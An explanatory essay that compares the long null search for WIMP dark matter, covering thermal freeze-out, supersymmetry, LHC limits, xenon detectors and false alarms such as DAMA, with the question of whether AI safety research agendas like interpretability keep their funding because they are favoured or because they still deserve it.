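# Null searches and favoured ideas: what the hunt for WIMP dark matter does and does not show about which AI safety agendas keep their resources

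## What is being compared?

Dark matter is unseen matter that makes up about 85% of all the matter in the universe. Astronomers have detected it only through its gravity, and nobody yet knows what it is made of. For about forty years physicists have concentrated their search on one candidate, the weakly interacting massive particle, or WIMP. They have no confirmed detection and are planning larger detectors. AI safety, the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, is much younger, but some of its favoured lines of research have also produced disappointing results, and researchers and funders have had to decide whether to continue them. In both fields one can ask whether an idea keeps its money and people because it is a favourite or because it still deserves them.

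### Dark matter and the WIMP

Galaxies rotate too fast for the matter that telescopes can see in them. A star on a circular orbit of radius r moves at a speed v given by v² = GM/r, where M is the mass inside the orbit and G is the gravitational constant. Beyond the bright part of a galaxy, M should barely grow, so v should fall, just as the outer planets move more slowly than the inner ones. Measured speeds instead stay roughly flat, which means that M keeps growing in proportion to r well beyond the visible stars. Mass also bends passing light, an effect called gravitational lensing, and according to Brown University's *LZ experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026), light bends around large galaxies more than their ordinary matter can explain. The cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the hot early universe, varies slightly in temperature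 across the sky. Radiation pressure pushed ordinary matter around in that early period but did not act on dark matter. The pattern of warm and cool patches therefore depends on how much there was of each, and cosmologists can calculate the amounts from the pattern.

A minority of researchers would rather change the law of gravity than add unseen matter. The philosopher Allzén (2024), in *Dark Matter*, describes their proposal, modified Newtonian dynamics, as the only current theoretical rival to dark matter, and adds a historical caution. Irregularities in the orbit of Uranus led astronomers to infer an unseen planet, and they found Neptune. They also inferred a planet, Vulcan, from irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan did not exist, and the irregularities were due to an error in the theory of gravity.

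The WIMP hypothesis involves three claims, each of which assumes the one before: that dark matter exists, that it is some kind of particle, and that the particle is a WIMP. Gravitational evidence supports the existence of dark matter but does little to identify it. A failed WIMP search counts against WIMPs but barely affects the case for dark matter.

A WIMP would have a mass of roughly one to a thousand protons and would interact with ordinary matter about as feebly as the weak nuclear force allows. If such particles fill the galaxy, they stream through the Earth constantly, and very occasionally one should strike an atomic nucleus. The 250 scientists and engineers of the LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ) experiment look for these collisions in a 10-ton tank of liquid xenon nearly a mile under South Dakota. A struck xenon atom gives off a flash of light and some loose electrons. An electric field pulls the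 electrons to the top of the tank, where they make a second flash. The relative brightness of the two flashes helps to distinguish a struck nucleus from everyday radioactivity.

On 1 September 2026 the LZ team announced a single event that known backgrounds explain poorly. Its significance is 2.6 sigma, meaning that background alone would produce something at least this odd about 0.5% of the time. Physicists require 5 sigma to claim a discovery, and the team does not claim one. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out the same day, in *Has LZ seen a WIMP?*, that an event can be unlikely to be background without being likely to be a WIMP.

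### AI safety and its agendas

Definitions of AI safety vary. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, restricts the term to technical work meant to stop future AI systems from having large, unintended bad effects, and leaves out deliberate misuse and policy. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a critique of the field's silence on racial harm, also counts work against misuse but excludes general research on making models reliable. Silva used a language model to apply this definition to 69,290 papers from ten large conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Much safety work never reaches a conference, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that AI companies do a growing share of it.

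An AI safety agenda is a line of research meant to make AI systems safe, with its own methods, goals and researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the practice of setting such agendas to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper that turned philosophers' worries about very capable machines into five technical problems. An agenda usually has a "theory of change", an account of how the research would make AI systems safer if it succeeded.

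One AI safety agenda is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which weaker models supervise stronger ones. According to the *Shallow Review*'s website, the plan is to find techniques that beat the standard method of training models on human ratings, track whether those techniques fail as models grow more capable, and use the ones that keep working to keep stronger systems aligned. The website puts the number of people working on it at 2 to 20 full-time equivalents. A group that size can change direction in a month, unlike a team that has just installed ten tons of xenon in a mine.

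Four agendas, or families of agendas, come up most often:

- Interpretability researchers try to work out from a model's internal activity how it produces its outputs. Silva found 761 conference papers on this between 2020 and 2025, over a third of all safety papers. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the state of the field, called the branch that tries to reverse-engineer networks probably its most broadly respected direction.
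- Scalable oversight is the search for ways in which people, or weaker models, can supervise systems that outperform them (113 papers).
- Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what it means for any system to have goals and make decisions (37 papers).
- Evaluations are tests of whether a model has a given capability, such as helping to build a weapon, or a tendency to misbehave.

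The count for evaluations depends heavily on the source. Silva found 11 conference papers in six years whose main subject was dangerous-capability evaluations, while the *Shallow Review* site lists 34 items under capability evaluations in its 2025 edition alone. The categories do not match exactly, and the *Shallow Review* includes blog posts and preprints that never appeared at a conference. Agendas whose researchers mostly write for online forums will look smaller in conference data than they are.

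### Null searches and negative results

A null search is a search that could have seen a signal of a stated strength and did not. Physicists state the strength as a cross-section, a measure in square centimetres of how likely a particle is to hit a nucleus. Suppose that a WIMP of some given mass and cross-section would produce 2.3 events on average during a detector's run, and that nothing else could produce any. The chance of seeing none at all would then be e^(−2.3), or about 10%. If the detector stays empty, physicists exclude that cross-section at 90% confidence, and every larger one with it. Repeating the calculation at each mass gives the exclusion limit, the line above which WIMPs of that type should have shown up. (Real detectors do have backgrounds, so the actual calculation is messier.)

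The conclusion from a null search is always conditional. When two xenon experiments, LUX and PandaX-II, found no WIMP candidates, the American Physical Society wrote that *if* the WIMP exists and has a mass between 10 and 1,000 GeV (a proton is about 1 GeV), then its cross-section lies below a very small value. The society compared this to hunting for lost car keys. You check the coat pocket, then the kitchen, then the car, and each empty place narrows down where the keys can be.

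A negative result about a method, by contrast, shows that a tool failed at particular tasks on particular models, or did no better than a simpler baseline method. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's 2025 report on sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into readable features. Such results have no equivalent of the exclusion limit. Ruling out one cross-section rules out all the larger ones, but a tool that fails to detect lying may still be good at finding planted backdoors, because the tasks can't be ordered so that failure at one implies failure at the others.

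Methods can also be improved, whereas a particle's properties are fixed. A range of WIMP cross-sections that physicists properly excluded ten years ago is still excluded. But an interpretability tool that lost to its baseline two years ago may have lost because of a fixable fault in its training, or because it was tested on the wrong model. Its defenders can always propose a better version, and sometimes they will be right.

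Another problem, which *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out, is that nobody can directly measure whether a sufficiently advanced AI has the right aims. Researchers instead use stand-ins, such as honesty evaluations or small models deliberately trained to misbehave, and judge how far the results carry over. A method can fail on a stand-in and still be useful for advanced AI, or the reverse.

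The contrast has limits, because null searches depend on choices too. The LZ team had already searched the same data for the simplest WIMP interactions, and the odd event turned up only after it widened the search to interactions that deposit more energy. Believers in dark matter particles can also hold on to their idea after null results. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017) notes that a dark matter particle might interact with ordinary matter only through gravity, in which case detectors would go on setting upper limits forever. The defender of a particle can retreat to a smaller cross-section much as the defender of a method retreats to the next version, but anyone can read off the exclusion limit how far the particle's defender has retreated, while there is usually no such number for a method.

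### A favoured idea, or a search worth its cost?

One reading of the persistence in both fields is that people favour the idea. They have built careers, equipment and reputations around it, newcomers copy those who seem to be doing well, and bad news gets too little weight. The essay *The Field of AI Alignment* makes this claim bluntly about AI safety. It holds that most people in the field are "searching for their metaphorical keys under the streetlight", meaning that they choose problems because they are easy. The essay mostly takes this as given, so its conclusion about where the field went wrong can be no firmer than that premise. *A rocket interpretability analogy* suggests a mechanism: people imitate visible success, and interpretability has more money, confidence and momentum to show than older, more philosophical safety research. That may well be true, but it would be equally true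 of a field that had become popular on its merits.

The rival reading is that the search is still worth its cost, even though the hypothesis has become less likely, because a discovery would matter a great deal, the next step is feasible, and the alternatives are no better. Rick Gaitskell, the spokesperson for LZ, made roughly this argument in Scientific American after an earlier null result, describing such results as an intrinsic part of testing a wide range of models. He would presumably have said this whichever reading was correct, since LZ is his experiment.

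Someone can also accept the worth-its-cost reading for the early years and the favoured-idea reading for the later ones. Nautilus' *What Dark Matter Needs Are New Kinds of Experiments* grants that it was common sense to begin with WIMPs, which had solid theoretical motivation, but objects that after 30 years "it hasn't worked". The dispute is mostly over when, if ever, the search stopped being worth its cost.

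Continued funding cannot settle this, because both readings predict it. Scientific American's *Physics Confronts Its Heart of Darkness* reported that null results from WIMP searches ruled out some of the most cherished models and also fed into plans for the next generation of detectors. A field attached to a favourite idea would build the bigger detector, and so would a field methodically testing smaller cross-sections. The time and papers that researchers devote to an idea are no better as a test. By 21 October 2026, seven weeks after LZ's announcement, *The Electron-Recoil Response Tail and the LZ High-Energy Event Background* (Bandyopadhyay, Ramasamy and TP, 2026) cited 109 papers on possible sources of the excess. Researchers might have been rushing to explain it with their favourite particle, or they might have been responding as any sensible field would to its best hint in decades.

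Raw totals are misleading in two other ways. Detectors take years to build and their data take years to analyse (the LZ event dates from June 2023), so this year's spending partly reflects decisions made before the latest results existed. And AI safety has grown so fast that an agenda can grow quickly while its share of the field shrinks. On Silva's figures, the annual number of safety papers grew 38-fold between 2020 and 2025, so an agenda whose output grew tenfold would have lost about three quarters of its share.

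It would be more telling to know whether money or people moved when the bad results came in, whether they moved more after worse results, and whether anyone said beforehand what would make them stop. It also matters whether the people who stayed lowered their credence, the probability they give to the hypothesis, since people can pursue an idea without believing it. The astrophysicist Dan Hooper, whom Allzén quotes, bet in 2005 that dark matter particles would be discovered within a decade. He lost, and afterwards wrote that many of the favourite candidates should have appeared by then, though he still thought a discovery might be close. A reasonable searcher would say this, but one physicist's candour is weak evidence about a whole field.

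No published study appears to compare WIMP searches with AI safety agendas, though there are passing remarks in online discussions, so anyone making the comparison has to draw on two separate literatures. The closest published comparison is between dark matter detection and SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* argues that the two searches are similarly speculative, that either might never find anything, and that SETI nonetheless gets far less money. That gap would be evidence of favouritism if the two searches were equally promising, but physicists had gravitational evidence that *something* was out there before they built any WIMP detectors, and SETI has nothing comparable. How much of the gap this evidence justifies depends on how good the reasons were for expecting that something to be a WIMP.

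## Why did physicists expect to find WIMPs?

Physicists expected to find WIMPs for two reasons. First, a particle that interacts with about the strength of the weak nuclear force would have survived the Big Bang in roughly the right quantity to be dark matter. Second, the mass of the Higgs boson is puzzlingly small, and the most popular explanation also includes a particle of this kind. Physicists developed the two arguments separately, so their agreement impressed people.

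### Thermal freeze-out

*The WIMP Paradigm* (Feng, 2022), a set of lectures for graduate students, explains how WIMPs would have been left over from the Big Bang through a process called thermal freeze-out. At first the universe was so hot and dense that collisions between ordinary particles constantly created pairs of WIMPs, while WIMPs annihilated one another back into ordinary particles just as fast. Once the universe had cooled to a temperature T (measured as an energy) below the WIMP's mass m, few collisions had enough energy to make new WIMPs, but the existing ones went on annihilating, and their number dropped roughly as e^(−m/T). It would have dropped almost to zero if the universe had not also been expanding. Expansion spread the WIMPs so thinly that they almost stopped meeting and annihilating, and those that remained would still exist today. For a WIMP of 100 GeV, freeze-out happened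 about a nanosecond after the Big Bang, when T was about a twentieth of m.

The equation for the number of WIMPs per unit volume, n, is

dn/dt = −3Hn − ⟨σv⟩(n² − n_eq²)

where H is the expansion rate of the universe and n_eq is the number density that WIMPs would have in equilibrium. The annihilation rate ⟨σv⟩ is the cross-section for two WIMPs to annihilate times their relative speed, averaged over all of them. The 3Hn term is the thinning by expansion. The n² term is annihilation, which takes two WIMPs, and the n_eq² term is the creation of new pairs.

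Freeze-out happens when n⟨σv⟩, the rate at which any one WIMP annihilates with another, falls to about H. WIMPs that annihilate readily keep doing so for longer, so fewer survive, and the leftover mass density is inversely proportional to ⟨σv⟩. The WIMP's mass hardly affects this density, because heavier WIMPs leave fewer survivors but each one weighs more.

Bertone (2010), in *The moment of truth for WIMP Dark Matter*, gives the result as

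relic density ≈ (3 × 10⁻²⁷ cm³/s) / ⟨σv⟩

The relic density here is dark matter's share of the universe's total energy, about 27%, times a conventional factor of a little under a half that depends on today's expansion rate. Measurements put it at about 0.1, so the annihilation rate has to be about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ cm³/s. (More careful calculations give about 2 × 10⁻²⁶, according to Safdi (2023), in *TASI Lectures on the Particle Physics and Astrophysics of Dark Matter*.)

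### The WIMP miracle

If a WIMP's own mass is the only mass that matters, a rough estimate of its annihilation rate is ⟨σv⟩ ≈ α²/m², where α is a pure number for the strength of the interaction. For α = 0.01 and m = 200 GeV, α²/m² is 0.0001 divided by 40,000 GeV², or 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ GeV⁻². One GeV⁻² corresponds to 1.17 × 10⁻¹⁷ cm³/s, so the rate is 2.9 × 10⁻²⁶ cm³/s, very close to what cosmology requires. Physicists call this coincidence the WIMP miracle.

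The near-perfect match is partly due to the choice of 200 GeV. *Searches for Particle Dark Matter* (2011) used 100 GeV instead and got about 10⁻²⁵ cm³/s, which would leave several times too little dark matter. It claimed agreement only to within an order of magnitude, but still called this "a very strong hint". The measured strength of the weak force corresponds to an α of about 0.034, for which the same formula gives a best mass of about 660 GeV. Feng allows for a factor of two either way in the estimate and for two ways of annihilating, and finds that masses from about 100 GeV to 1 TeV (1,000 GeV) would work.

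Many other particles would pass the same test, because the relic density fixes only the ratio of α to m. On this estimate, any particle with m ≈ 20,000 GeV × α would give the right density, such as one of 20 GeV with α = 0.001 or one of 2,000 GeV with α = 0.1. Bertone puts the allowed masses for the most common candidates at 10 to 100,000 GeV. The force also doesn't have to be the weak one. *Dark Matter Candidates from Particle Physics and Methods of Detection* (2010) describes hidden particles with forces of their own, whose masses and couplings could both be far from the weak force's values and still give the right density. Feng and his colleague Jason Kumar had named this the "WIMPless miracle", and Feng told Scientific American that it was "just as well motivated theoretically".

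But a particle does not get the right density merely by being a WIMP. If α stays at 0.01 and the mass varies from 10 GeV to 10 TeV, the range that Feng counts as WIMPs, the rough formula gives a leftover density from about 1/400 of the observed value to about 2,500 times it. The middle of the range could have been wrong by a factor of thousands, and it is right to within about ten. That is evidence for WIMPs, but it is hardly a miracle, and it supports hidden particles too. Arcadi, Dutra and colleagues (2017), in *The Waning of the WIMP?*, concede that the coincidence is not unique to the weak force, but they find it remarkable that physicists had independent reasons to expect new particles at just this mass.

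The calculation also assumes that the universe expanded in the standard way during its first nanosecond, a period nobody has observed. Hooper (2019), in *Will We Ever Find Dark Matter in the Universe?*, points out that unknown forms of matter could have made it expand faster or slower, which would have changed how much dark matter survived. Arcadi and colleagues note in the calculation's favour that the same kind of reasoning correctly predicts the amounts of the light elements, which formed a little later.

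### Supersymmetry and the Higgs boson

The independent reasons came mostly from the hierarchy problem. The Higgs boson has a mass of about 125 GeV, but quantum theory adds corrections to it that grow with the highest energy at which the Standard Model, the accepted theory of known particles and forces, still holds. If the model holds up to the energies at which gravity becomes strong, around 10¹⁹ GeV, then enormous quantities have to cancel to about 32 digits to leave the Higgs so light. No experiment rules out such a cancellation. Bertone described the case against it as "reasonable and aesthetically appealing" but not rigorous, since it depends on how much fine-tuning a physicist will tolerate.

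Supersymmetry removes most of the fine-tuning by giving every known particle a heavier partner. The partners' corrections to the Higgs mass have the opposite sign to those from the known particles, so the two nearly cancel. The remainder grows with the square of the partners' masses, so the cancellation works well only if the partners are not much heavier than the Higgs.

Some of these partners would make protons decay far too quickly, so theorists added a rule called R-parity. Ordinary particles count as +1 and partners as −1, and the product of these numbers must stay the same in every reaction. When a partner decays, it must therefore produce at least one lighter partner. The lightest partner is stable because there is no lighter one for it to decay into. In many versions of the theory it is the neutralino, an electrically neutral mixture of the partners of the photon, the Z boson (a carrier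 of the weak force) and the Higgs. With a mass near 100 GeV, this stable, weakly interacting particle would be a WIMP.

Nobody had invented supersymmetry to explain dark matter, and the 1997 review *WIMP and Axion Dark Matter* counted this strongly in the neutralino's favour. Feng more playfully describes a "well-worn path" on which theorists propose new particles to solve some problem, add a rule to make them consistent with existing data, notice that the theory now contains a WIMP, and "declare victory".

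The WIMP miracle worked less well for the neutralino than for a generic WIMP. In much of the simplest supersymmetric theory, the lightest neutralino is almost entirely bino, a component that annihilates too slowly and would leave far too much dark matter. The theory gives the right amount only in special cases, such as when another superpartner has almost the same mass and helps the neutralinos annihilate. *Dark matter production in the early Universe* (2014) asked whether this was a "WIMP miracle or non-miracle" and noted that the scheme works best with certain superpartners at 50 to 100 GeV, masses that colliders had excluded long before.

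### What the Large Hadron Collider did not find

If the partners were light enough to stabilise the Higgs mass, a powerful enough collider should produce them. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, near Geneva, looked powerful enough. Peskin (2007), in *Dark Matter and Particle Physics*, wrote that there were "strong arguments" that it would make dark matter particles. Earlier experiments had excluded the partners of quarks and gluons only up to about 300 GeV, and Peskin expected the LHC to find them over almost the whole range the theory allowed. WIMPs would escape unseen, but the momentum they carried off would be missing from the visible debris. Baer and Tata (2008), in *Dark matter and the LHC*, reported "high hopes" as the LHC was about to start.

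The LHC found the Higgs boson in 2012 but has found no supersymmetric partners. *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* (Greco, 2026) reports that the gluon's partner is excluded up to 2,250 GeV, some of the quarks' partners up to 1,700 GeV and the top quark's partner up to 1,230 GeV. *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production* (CMS Collaboration, November 2026) excludes charginos, the charged relatives of the neutralino, up to 1,120 GeV. These are best-case figures from simplified models. For instance, the CMS limit on the top quark's partner falls to 500–540 GeV when that partner is only slightly heavier than the neutralino. Still, *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025) describes a search of "nearly every accessible corner" with no discovery.

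Partners ten times heavier leave a correction to the Higgs mass about a hundred times larger, so each new limit makes supersymmetry a worse answer to the problem that made it attractive. Safdi concludes that without new particles near the mass of the Higgs, there is less reason to expect a WIMP there. This doesn't rule out WIMPs, because the freeze-out argument never depended on the Higgs, and some supersymmetric WIMPs are still possible, including the higgsino, the Higgs boson's partner, with a predicted mass of about 1 TeV. But defenders of supersymmetric dark matter can't keep proposing heavier partners indefinitely. Feng points out that very heavy partners would annihilate too slowly in the early universe and leave too much dark matter.

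### Forecasts and bets

Freeze-out also gave physicists a reason to think they could detect WIMPs. If two WIMPs can annihilate into ordinary particles, the same interaction should usually let a WIMP scatter off an ordinary particle. Peskin expected this scattering to have a cross-section of 10⁻⁴⁵ to 10⁻⁴⁴ cm², and thought underground detectors would reach that sensitivity within a few years. They did, and have since probed well below that range. Experiments had ruled out the simplest possibility, a WIMP that scatters by exchanging a Z boson at full weak strength, much earlier.

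*Screams for Explanation* (2018), a critique of how physicists use fine-tuning arguments, objects that they have repeatedly revised the expected cross-section to stay below the experimental limits. They have, but not necessarily to evade the evidence. The minimal supersymmetric theory has about 120 adjustable numbers, and theorists got definite predictions from it by making assumptions that eliminated most of them. Once detectors rule out the larger cross-sections, the surviving versions of the theory must predict smaller ones. The revisions are therefore no better than continued funding as evidence that physicists were clinging to a favoured idea.

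Forecasts that give a date are more useful. In 2011 the science blog The Last Word on Nothing collected several from the astronomers Vera Rubin and Martin Rees. *Welcome to the dark side* (Hogan 2007), a feature in Nature, described physicists who were convinced they were on the brink of a discovery. Hooper has described a bet he lost.

| Made in | By | Forecast | Told by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Vera Rubin | Discovery of dark matter within ten years | The Last Word on Nothing |
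| 1990 | Martin Rees | Discovery within ten years | The Last Word on Nothing |
| 2001 | Martin Rees | A "good chance" within ten years | The Last Word on Nothing |
| 2005 | Dan Hooper | Bet on discovery of dark matter particles within a decade | Hooper |
| 2006 | Martin Rees | Discovery within five years | The Last Word on Nothing |
| 2007 | Roberto Trotta | "Big discoveries" within ten years, or "big trouble" | Hogan |
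| 2010 | Gianfranco Bertone | Discovery of WIMPs within five to ten years, or their decline | Bertone |

Rubin was in the audience when Rees gave his 2006 forecast, and stood up to say that she knew of earlier predictions.

Physicists bet on supersymmetry too. In 2000 a group in Copenhagen wagered on whether anyone would detect a partner particle within ten years. They amended the terms in 2011 and settled the bet in August 2016 (Quanta Magazine, 2016). According to Symmetry's *Winners declared in SUSY bet*, the theorist Nima Arkani-Hamed, who lost, handed over a bottle of cognac. The same month the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek conceded a $1,000 bet, made in 2009, that the LHC would find a partner by July 2015. Physics Today's *Frank Wilczek pays up on bet over finding superparticles at the LHC* (2016) notes that the two sides had extended the deadline by a year because the collider was late.

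A list like this overstates how much physicists agreed. Failed forecasts by famous people make good stories, so they are more likely to be repeated, and someone took the other side of each bet. Rubin's and Rees's forecasts were also about dark matter in general, not WIMPs specifically. Even so, well-informed physicists clearly thought the odds of a discovery were good, and said when they expected it.

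Bertone's forecast is the most valuable of them because he said in advance what failure would mean. He wrote that if neither the LHC nor the detectors found anything in five to ten years, "the case for WIMPs will become weak". The ten years ended in November 2020. He also asked whether physicists should in that case build bigger and more expensive detectors or "simply stop, and focus on something different", and thought the answer would depend on what the colliders found.

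### The neglected rivals

WIMPs had at least two serious competitors. The axion is a very light particle proposed in 1977 to explain why the strong nuclear force treats matter and antimatter so evenly. According to CERN Courier's *How dark matter became a particle* (2017), three physicists showed in 1983 that axions could make up all the dark matter, the same year that the first papers on leftover neutralinos appeared. The sterile neutrino, a hypothetical relative of the known neutrinos that does not feel the weak force, became a candidate in 1993. Yet the neutralino became the most studied candidate, with many thousands of papers. In Gizmodo's *What Is Dark Matter and Why Hasn't Anyone Found It Yet* (2018), Hooper said that at least 15 years earlier physicists had used "dark matter" and "WIMPs" interchangeably.

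The theoretical case for axions was not obviously weaker than the case for WIMPs. The 1997 review treated the two as equals, the only candidates to have survived nearly twenty years of scrutiny, and noted that both came out of attempts to solve other problems. Leslie Rosenberg, co-spokesperson of the main American axion experiment, gave Hogan two reasons for the imbalance. Axion searches use a kind of radio receiver, which particle physicists were less used to, and "there's a tremendous bandwagon to supersymmetry, and WIMPs are riding on that". Rosenberg was not neutral, since he was competing with the WIMP searches for money and people.

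Physicists also had a good practical reason to prefer WIMPs, which they could look for in more ways than the rival candidates. One interaction implied signals in underground detectors, in colliders and in gamma rays from space, and as Bertone noted, searches in space could often use instruments that astronomers were building anyway. Sterile neutrinos barely interact with ordinary matter, and in 2007 it was unclear whether the axion's properties would fit what cosmologists needed. Some experts told Scientific American that the rivals stayed obscure partly because they offered fewer signals to look for and fewer interesting questions to work on. Ease of testing is a good reason to search for WIMPs first, but it does not make them more likely to exist.

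## What have the searches found?

Since 1987 experimenters have tightened the limit on the WIMP's cross-section by a factor of at least several million, and most of the apparent signals have disappeared on closer examination. No one has yet confirmed or explained the single event that the LZ team announced in September 2026.

### How a liquid xenon detector works

Dark matter near the Earth has a density of about 0.3 GeV per cubic centimetre. If it consists of 40 GeV WIMPs moving at around 300 km/s, about 225,000 of them pass through every square centimetre each second, nearly all without hitting anything. When one does hit a nucleus, the most energy it can pass on is

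E_max = 2μ²v²/m_A

where v is the WIMP's speed, m_A is the mass of the nucleus, and μ is the product of the two masses divided by their sum. For a 100 GeV WIMP moving at 250 km/s and a xenon nucleus of 122 GeV, this comes to about 34 keV, roughly the energy of one medical X-ray photon.

LZ records a collision as two flashes of light, one from the struck xenon and one from the electrons knocked loose. According to Uson (2026), it has 494 light sensors above and below the liquid xenon, which detect about one in nine of the ultraviolet photons in the first flash. The electrons take up to about a millisecond to drift up into a thin layer of gas, where they produce the second flash. Each electron that reaches the gas produces about 44 detected photons, so LZ can detect even a handful of electrons. The delay between the flashes gives the depth of the collision, and the pattern of light on the top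 sensors gives its horizontal position.

The ratio of the two flashes separates WIMPs from most radioactivity because gamma rays and beta decays mostly set electrons moving, while WIMPs and neutrons strike nuclei. A recoiling nucleus leaves a short, dense track in which more of the freed electrons recombine with xenon atoms. Recombination adds light to the first flash and removes charge from the second, so a nuclear recoil has a weaker second flash than an electron recoil with the same first flash. The separation is statistical, and occasionally an electron recoil loses so much charge that it looks like a nuclear recoil.

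Most of the remaining work is keeping radioactivity out. Liquid xenon is dense enough to stop most outside radiation near its edges (*Projected sensitivities of the LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ) experiment to new physics*, 2021), so researchers discard events near the walls and keep only those in an inner "fiducial" volume. Two more detectors surround LZ's xenon and flag stray neutrons and gamma rays. Around them are 230 tonnes of water, then nearly a mile of rock. Tom Shutt, one of the physicists who started the LZ group at the SLAC laboratory, said in SLAC's *LZ sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026) that the experiment depends on extraordinarily low radioactivity and on the ability to recognise what is left.

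How small a cross-section a detector can exclude depends first on its exposure, the fiducial mass multiplied by the running time. The expected number of collisions is

N = (number of nuclei) × (WIMPs per cm³) × v × σ_A × time

where σ_A is the cross-section for the whole nucleus. In a gentle collision all 131 or so protons and neutrons of a xenon nucleus respond together, which makes σ_A larger than the cross-section σ for a single one by a factor of 131² × (μ_A/μ_n)². Here μ_A and μ_n are the values of μ for the nucleus and for a single proton or neutron. For a 40 GeV WIMP the whole factor is about 18 million, which is why physicists like heavy nuclei.

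LZ's best published limit is 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ cm² at 40 GeV. Putting that into the formula gives about 1.3 collisions per tonne of xenon per year, or between five and six in the 4.2 tonne-years of exposure used to set the limit. The detector misses the faintest recoils, and the nucleus responds less coherently to the harder ones, so perhaps two or three would show up. That is close to 2.3, the expected number of events at which a detector that records none excludes a cross-section with 90% confidence.

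A detector's sensitivity also depends on its background and energy threshold. Liu (2026), in a talk on the XENONnT experiment, notes that without background, the smallest cross-section a detector can reach shrinks in proportion to exposure. With background, it shrinks only with the square root of exposure, so a detector must run four times as long to do twice as well. Light WIMPs cause weak recoils, so finding them requires a low energy threshold. The team running PandaX-4T, a Chinese xenon detector, has searched down to about 0.33 keV, according to *Hunting dark matter* (2026), a review of the field.

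### From germanium to ten tonnes of xenon

The first direct search used a germanium crystal of about 0.7 kg in the Homestake gold mine in South Dakota, where LZ now runs. Physicists had built crystals like this to study rare radioactive decays. In 1987 they used one to rule out a wide range of masses for dark matter made of heavy neutrinos that interact with the full strength of the weak force. But the crystal recorded only charge, so they could not tell a nuclear recoil from an electron recoil.

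The Cryogenic Dark Matter Search (CDMS) solved this by cooling germanium and silicon crystals to a few hundredths of a degree above absolute zero and measuring both heat and charge. It led the field for much of the 2000s. But crystals are hard to scale up because each new one adds surfaces and wiring, whereas a bigger tank of xenon has proportionally less surface and less background at its centre. From 2007, xenon detectors set most of the records.

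The table lists results that set or nearly set the record when they came out. All are for the simplest case, in which the WIMP bounces off the nucleus without changing (elastic scattering) and its interaction does not depend on spin.

| Year | Experiment | Mass searched | Best limit (cm²) | At a WIMP mass of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Homestake | 0.7 kg germanium | about 10⁻⁴⁰ (rough) | tens of GeV |
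| 2004 | CDMS II | 1 kg germanium | 4 × 10⁻⁴³ | 60 GeV |
| 2007 | XENON10 | 5 kg xenon | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 30 GeV |
| 2009 | CDMS II | about 4 kg germanium | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 70 GeV |
| 2012 | XENON100 | 34 kg xenon | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 55 GeV |
| 2013 | LUX | 118 kg xenon | 7.6 × 10⁻⁴⁶ | 33 GeV |
| 2017 | PandaX-II | about 350 kg xenon | 8.6 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 40 GeV |
| 2018 | XENON1T | 1.3 tonnes xenon | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 30 GeV |
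| 2021 | PandaX-4T | 2.7 tonnes xenon | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 40 GeV |
| 2024 | LZ | 5.5 tonnes xenon | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 40 GeV |

Between 2007 and 2024 the limit fell by a factor of about 20,000, halving roughly every 14 months. In the 17 years before 2004 it had halved about every two years. Larger detectors account for only part of the gain. According to Moraa (2026), the fiducial mass grew from 5 kg in XENON10 to 4,400 kg in XENONnT, while background fell from about 10,000 events per tonne per day to 0.3.

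Peskin's prediction had failed by 2013, at least for WIMPs of a few tens of GeV. Peskin had expected cross-sections of 10⁻⁴⁵ to 10⁻⁴⁴ cm², but XENON100 ruled out most of that range in 2012 and LUX ruled out the rest in 2013. The later limits are further evidence against WIMPs in general.

*Dark Matter Search Results from 4.2 Tonne-Years of Exposure* (Aalbers, Akerib and colleagues, 2024) reported the latest LZ limit, from 280 days of data. Szydagis (2026) notes that the background happened to produce fewer WIMP-like events than average, which strengthened the limit. A repeat of the same experiment would probably give a slightly weaker one.

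### False alarms

The longest-running claim of a detection comes from DAMA, an experiment with sodium iodide crystals under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. The Sun carries the Earth through the galaxy at about 230 km/s, and the Earth's motion round the Sun adds to this speed in June and subtracts from it in December. WIMP collisions should therefore peak in early June. DAMA's count rate has risen and fallen this way since the 1990s, with a significance above 12 sigma. This rules out chance as the cause, but the signal could still come from something else that varies with the seasons.

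Xenon experiments soon excluded any ordinary WIMP that could produce so large an effect. But dark matter might interact differently with sodium or iodine, so other teams had to repeat DAMA's measurement with sodium iodide. ANAIS-112 in Spain and COSINE-100 in South Korea did so, and neither found the modulation. Six years of ANAIS data, published in 2025, conflict with DAMA's result at about 4 sigma. When the COSINE team applied DAMA's method of subtracting background to its own data, the method created a yearly cycle, but with nearly the opposite timing to DAMA's, so the cause of DAMA's signal is still unknown. *State of the Art in Direct Dark Matter Detectors* (2026) cites two more sodium iodide projects working on the same test, SABRE and PICOLON.

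In 2013 the CDMS team reported three events in its silicon detectors where it expected about 0.7 from background. When it compared known backgrounds alone with a WIMP of about 9 GeV, it gave the background explanation a probability of 0.19%. LUX excluded the simplest version of that WIMP within months.

In 2020, the XENON1T team reported 285 low-energy electron recoils where it expected 232, an excess of more than 3 sigma. A WIMP would mainly cause nuclear recoils, so physicists discussed other explanations, including particles from the Sun, such as axions, and a trace of radioactive tritium in the xenon. The team then built XENONnT, which had about a fifth of the background, and found no excess in 2022.

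Physicists settled this within two years because the people who had seen the signal were already building a better detector. DAMA's result did not get a serious test for more than twenty years, partly because few others could grow sodium iodide crystals as pure as DAMA's. In both cases WIMP researchers tested promising results about as hard as anyone could ask, which is some evidence against the idea that they were only looking for confirmation.

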